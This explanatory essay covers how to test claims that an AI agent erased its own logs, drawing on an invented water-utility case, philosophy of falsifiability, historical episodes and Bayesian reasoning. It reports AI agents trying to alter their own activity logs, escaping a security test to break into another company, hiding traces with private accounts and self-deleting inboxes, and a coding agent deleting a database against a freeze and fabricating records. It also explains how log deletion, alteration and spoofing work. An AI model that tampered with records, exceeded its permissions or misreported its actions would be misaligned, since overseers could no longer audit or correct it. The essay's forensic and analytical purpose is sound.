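# Testing the claim that a rogue AI erased its own traces

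## What is being claimed, and about which records

An erasure claim is the assertion that an AI system deleted, altered or forged the records of what it did. People make such claims after something has gone wrong, often before anyone has examined the records closely, and they typically also allege that the AI system caused the harm. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their own activity logs during internal tests. Erasure claims are hard to judge because the records needed to settle them are the ones said to have been tampered with.

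In an invented case, a water utility lets an AI agent adjust its pumps overnight. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task step by step instead of only answering questions. A software firm runs the agent under contract and stores the agent's log on its own machines. At 02:25 one night the utility's control system fails, the pumps stop, and part of the town loses water pressure. When engineers open the agent's log the next morning, they find nothing between 02:10 and 02:50. By noon a state official has told reporters that the AI caused the failure and wiped the 40 minutes of log that would prove it, and has asked for emergency control of the software firm's systems.

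The operator is the organisation that runs an AI system and normally holds its logs, here the software firm. A gap is a stretch of time, or a kind of event, for which an expected record is missing. The official has observed a failure and a gap. Everything else in the statement is inference: that the agent caused the failure, that entries for those 40 minutes once existed, that the agent removed them, and that it did so to hide something. Some of these inferences could be true while others are false. The agent might have stopped the pumps and never touched the log, or the log might have lost 40 minutes on a night when the agent did nothing unusual.

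### Logs, transcripts and network records

A log is a time-ordered record of events on a computer system. A typical entry gives the time, the name of a program or account, and a few words on what happened. For example, an entry might record that at 02:09:41 the account "pump-agent" set pump 3 to 60 per cent. Programs write these entries automatically, but only for the kinds of event that somebody configured them to record. Engineers keep logs mainly to find faults. On an ordinary system, an administrator (a person or program with full rights over the machine) can edit or delete them.

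A transcript records an AI agent's reasoning, its commands and the results returned during one run. The model does not normally save this file. A surrounding program passes the model's commands to the tools, collects the results and stores the whole sequence. Some parts of a transcript deserve more trust than others. Commands and their results are events, which other machines may also have recorded. The reasoning is text the model generated, and it may not accurately explain why the model acted. AI Investigations, an open reference site for people who investigate AI incidents, advises them to treat an agent's statements about itself as artifacts, not testimony. Whether an agent says it deleted a log or denies it, the statement would be a reason to investigate.

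Network records come from the equipment that carries traffic between machines. They usually show which address connected to which, when, and how much data passed, but seldom what the data contained. The operator writes some of them, and its internet provider and the websites and suppliers at the far end write others. A counterparty record is one kept by someone the system dealt with, and it is valuable because of who holds it. In the invented case, the utility is a counterparty of the software firm. The utility's pump controllers keep their own record of each command that reaches them, in memory that neither the agent nor the firm can edit.

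In real incidents, the evidence is scattered much more widely. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Losey, in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, reports that OpenAI's investigation had involved more than seven billion logs, while Hugging Face saw roughly 15,000 to 17,000 attack events on its side. He expects the records of such an incident to be in several places, including the model's environment, the software that coordinates the agents, cloud infrastructure, third-party platforms and the tools that defenders used after the alarm. Someone who says that "the logs are gone" may therefore mean only one log out of many, so it helps to ask which.

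Another question is who could have changed the record. AI Investigations tells investigators to establish whether the agent could write to its own record. If the pump agent's account had no right to delete log entries, the official's claim requires that the agent obtained that right, which may have left traces elsewhere. The software firm can probably look up the agent's permissions within the hour. Its answer would be useful, but the firm has something to lose, so an outsider would want to see the settings as they stood that night.

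An investigator also cannot assume that the firm kept the records that matter. As of June 2026, the site AI Investigations listed as an open problem the lack of any standard for preserving an agent's session state, the text it was working from when it failed, or the commands it had carried out. According to the site, the evidence in practice is either never captured, held inside one company, or limited to what the operator happened to keep.

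### Four different assertions

"The AI wiped the log" can mean that something deleted entries, that something altered them later, that the entries were false when written, or that nothing ever recorded the event. These cases leave different evidence, but speakers easily switch between them, and a listener may not notice because an accurate record is missing in each case.

Deletion means that entries existed and no longer do. Suppose the software firm's log numbers its entries. If the last entry before the gap is 41,203 and the first one after it is 41,916, then 712 entries are missing. Deletion can also leave copies that the system had already sent elsewhere, or totals that another program had computed from the lost entries. Some systems also record the deletion. Windows, for example, writes a new entry when someone clears its security log.

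If the entry after 41,203 is 41,204, the more likely explanation is that the log wrote nothing for 40 minutes, though the numbering is weaker evidence if the suspect had full rights over the file. An event that was never recorded leaves no copy to recover. It may still leave an effect on someone else's equipment, such as a command in the pump controller's memory, and the log's settings or the state of the program that writes it may explain why entries are missing. This fourth possibility supports an erasure claim only if the AI system itself stopped the recording; if it didn't, the fault lies with whoever set up the log.

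Altering an entry later leaves no gap in the log. The entry for 02:20 is still there, with a time and a number, and looks like its neighbours. Showing that it was changed requires comparing it with an earlier copy, or a fingerprint of the earlier text, kept where the suspect could not reach it. Without either, there may be nothing to compare it with.

A spoofed entry is one that was false when it was written. All its copies match, and a log designed to expose later changes will pass its check because nobody changed the entry. Only a record from another source can contradict it. For example, the agent's log has "no action needed" at 02:24, but the pump controller's log has a stop command. Losey recounts that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were passing messages to one another on a shared board, and one of them observed, unprompted, that anyone could post there under any name.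 An investigator therefore cannot treat the name on such a message as proof of who sent it.

AI Investigations uses a case from July 2025 as its reference for damaged evidence. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes, wrongly said the data could not be restored, and fabricated records. The site files the case under "no investigation published", so the details come from the public record, not a forensic examination. Even taken at face value, the case does not involve an AI wiping its log. The agent deleted a database and damaged the evidence by adding falsehoods.

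A gap in the records can mean that entries were deleted or that they were never made. By itself, it is not evidence that entries were altered or that false ones were added. An official who points to 40 missing minutes and then says the surviving entries are forgeries is making a second claim, which needs its own evidence.

News coverage can quickly blur these distinctions. On 1 October 2026 the forensics firm Asymmetric Security published an analysis of OpenAI agents that had gathered data from government and other public websites. The Straits Times put "covered up tracks" in its headline, but its article describes two different acts. The agents used private accounts on a web-analysis service, which hid their searches from outsiders, though the service may well still have a record of them. They also used temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. Only the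 second act involves deletion. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak covered the same analysis in *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*, which says the agents "erased records" and went on to delete access logs or make them inaccessible. Both articles add that Asymmetric could not tell whether the agents meant to conceal anything. The Straits Times also mentions OpenAI's August admission about its models' own logs. That admission concerns different records in a different setting, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that agents had hacked a government and then successfully wiped OpenAI's logs.

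### What makes the claim testable

A claim is testable, or falsifiable, if a finding that someone could actually obtain would count against it. "The agent deleted its log entries for 02:10 to 02:50" is testable because an unbroken sequence of entry numbers would count against it, as would proof that the agent lacked permission to delete anything. "The AI hid what it did" is much harder to test until the speaker says which record the AI hid and how one would know if it had not. Whether a claim is testable does not determine whether it is true. An AI system might really have destroyed every trace of an act, and a person who said so would be right but unable to show it. Listeners could not tell that person from someone who was mistaken or lying, which becomes a practical problem once the speaker asks for something on the basis of the claim.

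### What an erasure claim could justify

A claim that an AI system erased its logs can be used to justify taking control of the system. Operators normally respond to a failure by reading the logs, finding the fault and repairing it. If the system can hide what it does, that no longer works, and shutting it down or putting someone else in charge of it can seem like the only safe course. This is a good argument if the claim is true, but it sounds just as convincing when nobody can check the claim, and anyone who wants control for other reasons can use it.

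The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act against an AI company if an AI system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, even if no harm resulted. The Secretary would first have to determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such a "covered incident" had occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct would also qualify. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to cut off users, stop running the model or shut the system down, in proportion to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in effect, and a request not answered within five days would be treated as denied. The company could also challenge the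 order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill sets no standard of evidence for the Secretary's finding. It requires the company to preserve the model and its telemetry (the data a system sends out about its own running), which is roughly what a later test of the claim would need, but only once the order is issued. The audit that follows is meant to verify that the company obeyed, not that the concealment took place. The Secretary must describe the determination in a report to Congress, and a doubtful finding might come to light there or in court.

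Still, the bill would not give the official in the invented case what they want. It includes no power to take over systems and no structured testing. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would not cover a small software firm, though it might cover the developer of the model the firm uses. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in January, but it was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

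California law already has a related definition. In the copy of the statute on the legal site CounselStack, a "critical safety incident" includes a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such an incident creates a duty to report, a much milder consequence than a shutdown.

Officials also have general emergency powers, but opinions differ on how far these reach. Frazier (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that many state emergency laws let a governor commandeer private property. He fears that talk of AI catastrophe will make such powers routine before any emergency has happened, and wants objective, verifiable findings to come first. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that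 if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly, and that they would realistically have to go through the courts to shut it down. Both may be right, since a power can be broad in law but slow to use. In the water utility's case, an official who finds the lawful route too slow has a reason to stress urgency, and a claim that an AI has just destroyed the evidence makes that easy to do.

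So far this is only a risk. A limited search of the news up to 4 December 2026 found no official who had used an erasure claim to seek emergency powers over AI systems. The closest case was on 2 December, when Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally do that, and that no vote followed. Sanders was asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, his grounds were jobs, privacy, children's well-being, democracy, cyberattacks and the survival of the human race. He cited the Australian prime minister's statement that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's health care system, but in the reported remarks he did not mention missing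 or altered logs.

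## How a missing record is turned into proof of the alarm

The state official in the invented case started from a fact anyone could check, a 40-minute gap in the agent's log. Suppose the software firm, the utility and the state now spend a week investigating the gap, and the official has an answer for whatever they find.

### Four moves that cover every finding

The engineers first point out that the entry numbers are unbroken, as they would be if nobody had deleted anything. The official replies that an agent able to delete entries could also renumber the rest, and still takes the missing record to mean that the log was wiped.

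Next they find two records that disagree. The firm's billing system, which charges for each call to the AI model, shows no calls after 02:12, while the utility's network equipment shows traffic from the firm at 02:20. A billing clock running eight minutes slow would explain the gap, but the official says that the agent altered the billing record and overlooked the network record.

The pump controllers' own list of commands is complete for the night, and the agent's last command came at 02:09, sixteen minutes before the failure. This is about the strongest evidence there could be in the agent's favor, since neither the agent nor the firm can edit the list. But the official concludes that the list must be a forgery, because an AI that could bring down the pumps would hardly leave the command that did it in the record.

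Finally, the state's own forensic examiners report that the log stopped because its disk was full and that they found no sign of tampering. The official thinks the agent has fooled them. When the examiners answer that they also checked equipment the agent could not reach, the official points out that they have done paid work for AI companies.

A record of those 40 minutes can be missing, conflict with another record, or be complete and consistent, and the people who examine it can report tampering or none. A report of tampering supports the official's claim directly, and the official interprets every other finding as support too. The official could therefore have announced the result before the week's work began. A claim is self-sealing when its holder counts every possible finding, including contrary ones, as support.

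Each of the four readings could be true by itself. Agents and people do delete entries, faults and intruders do alter records, and examiners are sometimes wrong or corrupt. But the readings are hard to combine into a single account of all the findings. For example, an agent that can rewrite a pump controller's memory without trace had no need to leave a 40-minute gap in its own log. The official has never had to reconcile the readings, because each answer came on a different day in reply to a different finding.

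### Popper on rescuing a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper was already worried about this pattern in 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling the Viennese psychologist Alfred Adler that year about a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory, which explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler immediately explained the case using his theory, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

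Popper illustrated the problem with one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save one. Adler's theory explains both, since the first man needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. The theory therefore cannot be used to predict which man to expect. The official's claim likewise explains both the missing log and the complete one. Popper contrasted Adler's theory with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars seen close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could look for the shift during an eclipse, and its absence would have refuted the theory.

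Popper thought that psychoanalysis had never been testable but that Marx's theory of history had been. When some of the theory's predictions failed, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper says a theory can always be rescued in this ad hoc way, but it then loses some or all of its scientific standing. The official's claim has been rescued in the same way. "The agent deleted the entries" was a good hypothesis on the first morning. The official can still believe it at the end of the week, but can no longer offer the week's findings as evidence for it.

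In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper lists ways to save a theory from an unwelcome result: adding a new assumption, changing what a term means, questioning the experimenter's reliability or even honesty, or doubting the theorist's competence. He proposes rules rather than rejecting all of these out of hand, since a physicist, he says, may be quite right to distrust reports of occult phenomena. Two of the rules apply easily to a dispute about logs.

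Popper accepts an added assumption only if it makes the theory more testable. Suppose the official says that the agent reached the controllers' memory through the maintenance connection that the manufacturer uses for repairs. This makes the theory more testable, because the manufacturer can check whether anyone used the connection that night. If the official says only that the agent must be cleverer than people thought, there is nothing further to check. Popper also holds that one may reject a repeatable experiment only in the light of a counter-experiment. Someone who distrusts the state's examiners should therefore ask for a second examination and agree in advance to accept its result.

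Popper says that only observations made as tests really support a theory, and that the parties must therefore agree beforehand which observations would refute it. He asks whether psychoanalysts had ever agreed on such criteria. One can ask the official the same question on the first morning, when it is much easier to answer honestly than on the fifth.

### Excuses that come with the claim

The official need not be dishonest. Boudry (2011) explains why in his philosophy thesis, *Here be Dragons*, in a chapter he also published as a paper with his supervisor, Johan Braeckman. He describes two ways of protecting a belief from criticism. An immunising strategy is an outside argument that defenders add when the belief is in trouble. Some astrologers, for instance, word their predictions vaguely, though astrology doesn't require it. An epistemic defence mechanism is part of the belief itself. Freud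 held that people resist psychoanalysis because they harbour the wishes it uncovers, so his theory already included an explanation of its critics. Boudry admits that the two are often hard to tell apart.

Suspicion of a concealer is a defence mechanism in this sense. Anyone who supposes that an agent hides its traces should expect missing traces and false trails, so the official can arrive at all four moves by reasoning naturally from that assumption. Boudry compares the effect to looking at a hollow mask from behind and still seeing an ordinary face that bulges outwards. He adds that such moves need not involve much conscious planning. An investigator who accuses the official of bad faith may therefore be mistaken, and the accusation will probably reinforce the official's distrust of investigators.

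Caution also makes the error tempting. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) compares people's readiness to suspect hidden causes to a smoke detector, which is worth having even though it sometimes gives false alarms. Such caution may be a good reason to run the pumps by hand for a few nights, but it has no bearing on whether the controllers' list is a forgery.

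Boudry describes two further devices that can accompany the four moves. One is to shrink a claim when it meets trouble. Boudry recounts that after Christ failed to return in 1873–74 as predicted, Jehovah's Witnesses held that he had returned as an invisible spirit. The other is to retreat to a safer claim when challenged and go back to the bolder one afterward. Boudry illustrates this with the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's image of a castle whose owner prefers the open land outside and retreats to the stone tower only under attack. In the utility case, the official says that the AI wiped the log, sees the unbroken numbering, and then says the real point was that nobody can account for the AI's actions during those 40 minutes, which nobody disputes. That afternoon the official asks the governor for emergency control of the firm's systems, again saying that the AI wiped the log. A dated copy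 of the original words makes this switch much harder.

The other device is a hidden cause whose strength nobody can measure except by its effects. Freud used the amount of libido to explain why some people fall ill and others do not, but conceded that one could infer the amount only after the illness had appeared. An agent's skill at concealment can be used in the same way. If the only measure of that skill is how little evidence has turned up, every fruitless search raises the estimate. But engineers can measure it in other ways, such as giving the same model the same permissions on a copy of the system and seeing whether it can alter the log. The failed attempts in OpenAI's internal tests give some idea of what such a measurement looks like, though they concern other models in another setting.

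### When someone really is hiding the evidence

So far the argument is too easy on the software firm. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, points out that people with something to hide try to avoid detection, unlike neutrinos, which are merely hard to detect. Investigators can therefore reasonably expect misleading data when they have reason to think somebody is producing it. For this reason Keeley rejects the usual complaint that conspiracy theories are bad because they can't be falsified. He thinks the demand for falsifiability is fair only where there is no reason to believe that powerful agents are steering the investigation away from the truth. Investigators who applied it strictly to his examples, Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to Nicaraguan rebels, would have given up too early.

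One of President Nixon's White House tapes has a famous gap of about eighteen and a half minutes that contains only a buzz. The experts who examined it for the court in the Watergate case concluded in 1974, from evidence on the tape itself, that somebody had made at least five separate erasures by working the recorder's controls by hand. The experts could not recover the words or establish who had erased them.

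OpenAI's models did try to change their own logs, so the official's suspicion has some basis, and a firm does not answer it by replying "you are only explaining away the lack of evidence". But Keeley goes too far when he writes that in such cases contrary evidence and lack of evidence can and ought to count in the theory's favour. If an AI hid its traces, that would explain why a search found nothing, so the claim could still be true. The empty search does not support the claim, though, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing when the AI did nothing as when it hid what it did.

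Keeley says conspiracy theories are built on errant data, meaning data that the accepted account leaves unexplained or that would contradict it if true. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, doubters pointed to early reports that federal agents had received a warning. They also asked why Timothy McVeigh, supposedly a capable plotter, had driven away in a car without number plates. Keeley answers that even the best possible account would not fit all the data, because some of the data are wrong. Anyone who searches a busy computer system will likewise always find a few oddities.

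According to Keeley, the theory's flaw is that believing it requires more and more distrust. In the Oklahoma case, suspicion fell at first on a few people in the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms. When the FBI investigated and reported no such plot, the theory had to include the FBI in the plot, along with journalists who must have discovered the truth and kept quiet. Each addition made the theory less believable. The official's claim has grown in the same way. On the first morning, it required one agent with the right to delete log entries. By the end of the week, it required an agent that could also rewrite a billing system and a pump controller, and a team of examiners who were either fooled or complicit.

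Keeley's underlying point is that a person who comes to distrust every institution that collects and tests facts has no grounds left for believing anything, including the conspiracy. Few people have checked for themselves that gold is an element, and nearly everyone relies on institutions for such facts. The official is close to this position of total distrust. The only reason to think anything is missing between 02:10 and 02:50 is the firm's own log, which the official trusts up to 02:10 and from 02:50 on.

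### Telling a fair appeal to concealment from a self-sealing one

Keeley does not think that any rule can sort warranted suspicions from unwarranted ones in advance, since Watergate has all the outward features of a bad conspiracy theory. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, tries at least to say when the distrust has gone too far. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that an event usually leaves many separate effects, a few of which are enough to show that it happened. A murderer who wants to leave no trace must remove each footprint and fingerprint separately. In the utility case, a stop command from the agent would have passed through the firm's server, an internet provider, the utility's network equipment and the pump controller. Any of these may have kept a record, and the agent would have had to tamper with each one.

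An appeal to concealment is fair in the first hours, because nobody has searched properly and a concealer would not leave the evidence in plain view. As competent searches come back empty, Boudry argues, the person making the appeal must either accept that a real cover-up would have come to light by now or say that the searchers belong to it. But a cover-up that includes the searchers is larger and should have left more traces, and explaining why those are missing too requires a still larger cover-up.

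Boudry's argument is about human conspiracies, and it is weaker when applied to a single AI agent. An agent has no accomplices who might confess, and it may do all its work on a few machines where one account controls every record. Agents that work together leave more traces because they have to exchange messages, as the Hugging Face attackers did on their shared board. Boudry also concedes that known conspiracies are a biased sample, because nobody hears of the perfect ones. The same must be true of perfect erasures by AI systems. He notes that a lack of evidence is less informative in a closed, authoritarian society than in an open one. By the same reasoning, an empty search does little to remove suspicion when the operator holds every record and lets nobody else look.

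Boudry objects that the perfect-conspiracy argument works for too many culprits. One can build several contradictory theories from the same event and evidence, all equally safe from refutation. The official's four moves could be used just as well to accuse the utility's night engineer, a rival software firm or the official. One can therefore test an appeal to concealment by replacing the AI's name with someone else's. If the argument still works, it gives no reason to suspect the AI in particular.

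Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulations*, considers the habit of dismissing any contrary evidence central to conspiracy theories. Other philosophers object that hardly anyone is completely immovable, that scientists also protect good theories from single bad results, and that reasonable people can disagree about when to give up a theory. These are good reasons not to judge a claim by its type. An investigator should not assume that everyone who alleges an erasure is closed-minded, and can find out by asking them what result would change their mind.

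A fair version of the official's claim might start with the firm's settings from that night, which show that the agent's account had the right to delete log entries. If the agent stopped the pumps and then removed the evidence, the controllers should still hold a stop command from shortly before 02:25. If they hold none, the official will withdraw the claim, unless someone can show how the agent could have reached the controllers' memory. This version still openly appeals to concealment, but someone has checked that the agent could do what the official accuses it of, and the official has said what result would make them withdraw the claim.

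### The sabotage that did not happen in 1942

Officials have acted before on claims that treat missing evidence as proof. In February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor, Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the Army on the West Coast, recommended removing people of Japanese descent from the region. He wrote that the absence of sabotage so far was a "disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come. Five days later, President Roosevelt signed the order permitting the removal, and the government went on to confine about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

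DeWitt reasoned like the official faced with the controllers' clean list in the utility case, though what was missing was an event rather than a record. He would certainly have cited sabotage if there had been any. He cited its absence instead, and he named no date after which continued quiet would count as evidence against the threat.

DeWitt's final report on the removal, which the War Department released in 1944, also made a more definite claim, that people on shore had been in radio contact with enemy submarines. Others could check this against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates radio, which had monitored signals along the coast and kept its own records. In an office memorandum dated 9 March, Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote that his department, the FBI and the FCC were in dispute with the War Department over numerous false statements in the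 report, including the radio claim. He advised the government not to cite the report to justify the removal. He added that the War Department had deliberately avoided the consultation the Justice Department requested before publication. According to the archive's summary of *Memo from Francis Biddle to Harold Ickes on DeWitt's Final Report* (Biddle, 1944), the attorney general wrote to the interior secretary a month later that the FCC had refuted parts of the report.

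The government's lawyers did not plainly tell the Supreme Court about this dispute, and in December 1944 the court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had defied the removal order. Researchers found the papers in government archives nearly forty years later, and Korematsu's lawyers used them to reopen the case. A federal judge set the conviction aside in 1983 and found in her 1984 opinion that the government had withheld relevant information from the courts.

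The archives also held evidence of a real erasure, carried out by the department that had raised the alarm. War Department officials had altered DeWitt's report before releasing it and had burned copies of the original printing. One copy survived, and comparing it with the released version showed what they had changed.

### Iraq's missing weapons records

After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and destroy them under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock that summer and could later produce few records to prove it. Inspectors found that what Iraq had made did not match what it could show it had used or destroyed. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, described an Iraqi air force document that left some 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for.

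Suspicion was reasonable at first, because Iraq had hidden weapons work from inspectors for years and in 1995 admitted to a much larger biological weapons programme than it had declared. This is exactly Keeley's situation, since the party under investigation could hide evidence and had done so. Even so, Blix warned the Security Council in February 2003 against concluding that weapons existed because nobody could account for them, though he did not rule out that they existed.

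Others treated the missing records as evidence of hidden weapons. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no stockpile. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, said that their failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found that analysts had started by assuming that Iraq was hiding such weapons and had discounted information that contradicted this.

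The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, settled the question. It could visit any site, question captured officials and read the government's papers. Its leader, Charles Duelfer, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and that there was no credible sign that it had resumed production, though the team did find a small number of old chemical munitions. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep Iran guessing about what he had, which helps explain why Iraq had been so slow to clear up the doubt.

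## Stating the claim as a test and weighing a gap

The state official in the utility case could count every finding as support for the claim because nobody had asked beforehand what each finding would mean. An investigator can prevent this by getting the claim in writing before anyone opens another record.

The timing matters because a self-sealing argument looks like ordinary evidence to people who hear only part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an example from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described in 1631 how accusers treated an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. If a woman was afraid in prison, she was guilty, and if she was calm, she was putting on a bold front. Spee had seen enough cases to know both halves of each argument, but people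 who followed a single trial heard only the half that applied to that woman. If her accusers had first had to write down which behaviour would show innocence, they could not have named any.

### Writing the claim down

A usable statement names the system, the hours, the records, the access that the erasure needed, the traces it should have left, and the finding that would end the claim. The official's could read like this:

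| What to write down | Entry for the utility case |
|---|---|
| System | The pump agent, using the account "pump-agent" on the software firm's server |
| Hours | 02:10 to 02:50 by the server's clock; the pumps failed at 02:25 by the utility's clock |
| Records | The agent's own log on that server, and no other record |
| Access needed | The right to delete entries from that log, which the firm's settings for that night should show |
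| Expected traces | Missing entry numbers, and a stop command from the agent in the pump controllers' memory shortly before 02:25 |
| Finding that ends the claim | A complete controllers' list with no such command, or settings that gave the account no way to delete entries |

"The AI" would be too vague a name for the system, because it could mean the agent, the model behind it, or the program that runs the agent and saves its log. If that program dropped the entries because of a bug, the agent did not erase them. The claim also needs to identify which machine's clock the times come from, because the start of the gap and the failure are only fifteen minutes apart, and the clocks on two machines can easily differ by half that.

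Naming the records limits the claim to those records. If the official later decides that the agent also forged the controllers' list, that charge needs its own entries for access and traces.

The last line is the hardest to write. The official is claiming both that the agent stopped the pumps and that it deleted the entries showing this. A clean controllers' list would refute the first claim. The agent might still have deleted entries for some other reason, but the official could no longer say it had hidden the cause of the failure. The software firm should fill in the same six lines for its explanation. If it blames a full disk, it should say which disk, when it filled up, and what measurement of free space would prove the firm wrong.

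Starting from written hypotheses also saves work. *Engineering Adaptive Digital Investigations using Forensics Requirements* (2014) tested this on a copy of a computer's disk, using software that considered only the events needed to judge each hypothesis. It used much less evidence than a traditional investigation and got consistent, slightly more accurate results. The software rated one hypothesis only 75 per cent likely because it had to assume that one of the events had happened. The missing event lowered support for that hypothesis, whereas the official counts a missing event in the claim's favour. The firm should still preserve everything, because someone may later need a record that neither side thought of.

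Investigators should also check what their tools assume about the evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on software that detects intrusions from a computer's records, examined these assumptions in 38 papers. Of those, 28 either treat the logs or the software that captures them as reliable, or leave out tampering. None of the detectors came with a statement of which conclusions would still hold if someone had deleted, delayed or forged records. An expert who reports such a tool's result on the pump agent should therefore say whether that result depends on the disputed log.

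The survey also describes tools that check compliance with a policy and, when a log is incomplete, decide only what the log can settle and leave the rest open. A test of the official's statement also needs to allow "undetermined" as an answer. If the controllers keep only the last hour of commands, examining them the next morning neither supports nor refutes the claim.

### What one gap is worth

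Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts from the prior, the probability of the claim before that evidence. Suppose the official's claim has a prior of 5 per cent. If it is true, the log will have a gap around the time of the failure in 80 per cent of cases, and in the rest the agent will have filled it with false entries. If the claim is false, the log will still have a gap in 20 per cent of cases. These figures and those in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates of how real AI systems behave.

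Now imagine 1,000 failures like this one. The claim is true in 50 of them, and 40 of those have a gap. It is false in the other 950, and 190 of those have a gap. That makes 230 gaps, of which the agent caused 40, or about 17 per cent. As a formula:

P(claim | gap) = P(gap | claim) × P(claim) ÷ P(gap) = 0.80 × 0.05 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 0.17

Here P(gap | claim) means the probability of a gap if the claim is true, and 0.23 is the share of all cases that have a gap.

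The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is the probability of a finding if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Before anyone opened the log, the odds were 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 makes them 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent again. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains why courts might want DNA evidence in this form. The laboratory can work out the ratio from the DNA alone, while the prior odds depend on all the other evidence in the case.

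Only 20 per cent of innocent cases have a gap, but innocent cases are so much more common to begin with that they still account for 83 per cent of the gaps. Readers can easily mistake the 20 per cent for an 80 per cent chance that the agent is guilty.

An examiner can also mislead by reporting that a gap is "consistent with" deletion, because the gap may be just as consistent with a full disk, and the phrase covers only half of the ratio. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024), which applies the method to bridge and baseball, quotes forensic guidance on wording. Under that guidance, examiners who describe the strength of a finding in words must choose words that fit the ratio. If they cannot assign a ratio, for instance because they know too little, they cannot properly evaluate the finding.

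The false side of the ratio must also cover every explanation other than the claim. In the DNA tutorial, we can assume that either the suspect or somebody else left the sample. In the utility case, the alternatives include a full disk, a bug, an intruder, and a technician at the software firm who deleted entries to hide a mistake. Missing entry numbers might therefore be strong evidence that somebody deleted entries but quite weak evidence that the agent did.

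What matters most is how often logs have gaps for innocent reasons. If the firm keeps such good records that only 1 per cent of innocent cases have a gap, the ratio is 80, and the same 40 missing minutes raise the probability of the claim from 5 per cent to about 81 per cent. The official and the firm could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same gap because they disagree about the firm's record keeping. They can settle that disagreement by counting earlier gaps in the same log, and some measured rates of missing logs are also available.

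An outsider should count how often the firm's logs fail, because the firm has a stake in the answer. Saying that the logs never fail would make the gap look worse for its agent, while saying that they fail all the time would help clear the agent but would also admit that the firm keeps poor records of a system that runs a town's pumps.

### Why an intact log must count against the claim

Suppose instead that the log is intact. In the original example, with innocent gaps in 20 per cent of cases, that happens in 770 of the 1,000 cases, and the claim is true in only 10 of those. An intact log therefore lowers the estimate from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

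A gap turns up 23 per cent of the time and raises the estimate to 17.4 per cent. An intact log turns up the other 77 per cent of the time and lowers it to 1.3 per cent. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two estimates contribute 4 points and 1 point, which add up to the original 5 per cent.

This happens whatever numbers one chooses, because the cases with a gap and the cases without one together make up all the cases. Yudkowsky calls the rule conservation of expected evidence and writes it as

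P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. If one result would raise the estimate, the other must lower it. The two changes need not be equally large, since a rare result can move the estimate a long way while a common one moves it only a little. But nobody can design an investigation that should be expected, on average, to make them more confident than they already are.

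The official breaks this rule. Suppose the official would put the claim's probability at 17 per cent after seeing a gap and at 10 per cent after seeing an intact log, reasoning that only a skilled concealer leaves no gap. The weighted average of the two is nearly 12 per cent. The official must give up one of the two inferences unless the official's probability was already that high before anyone opened the log.

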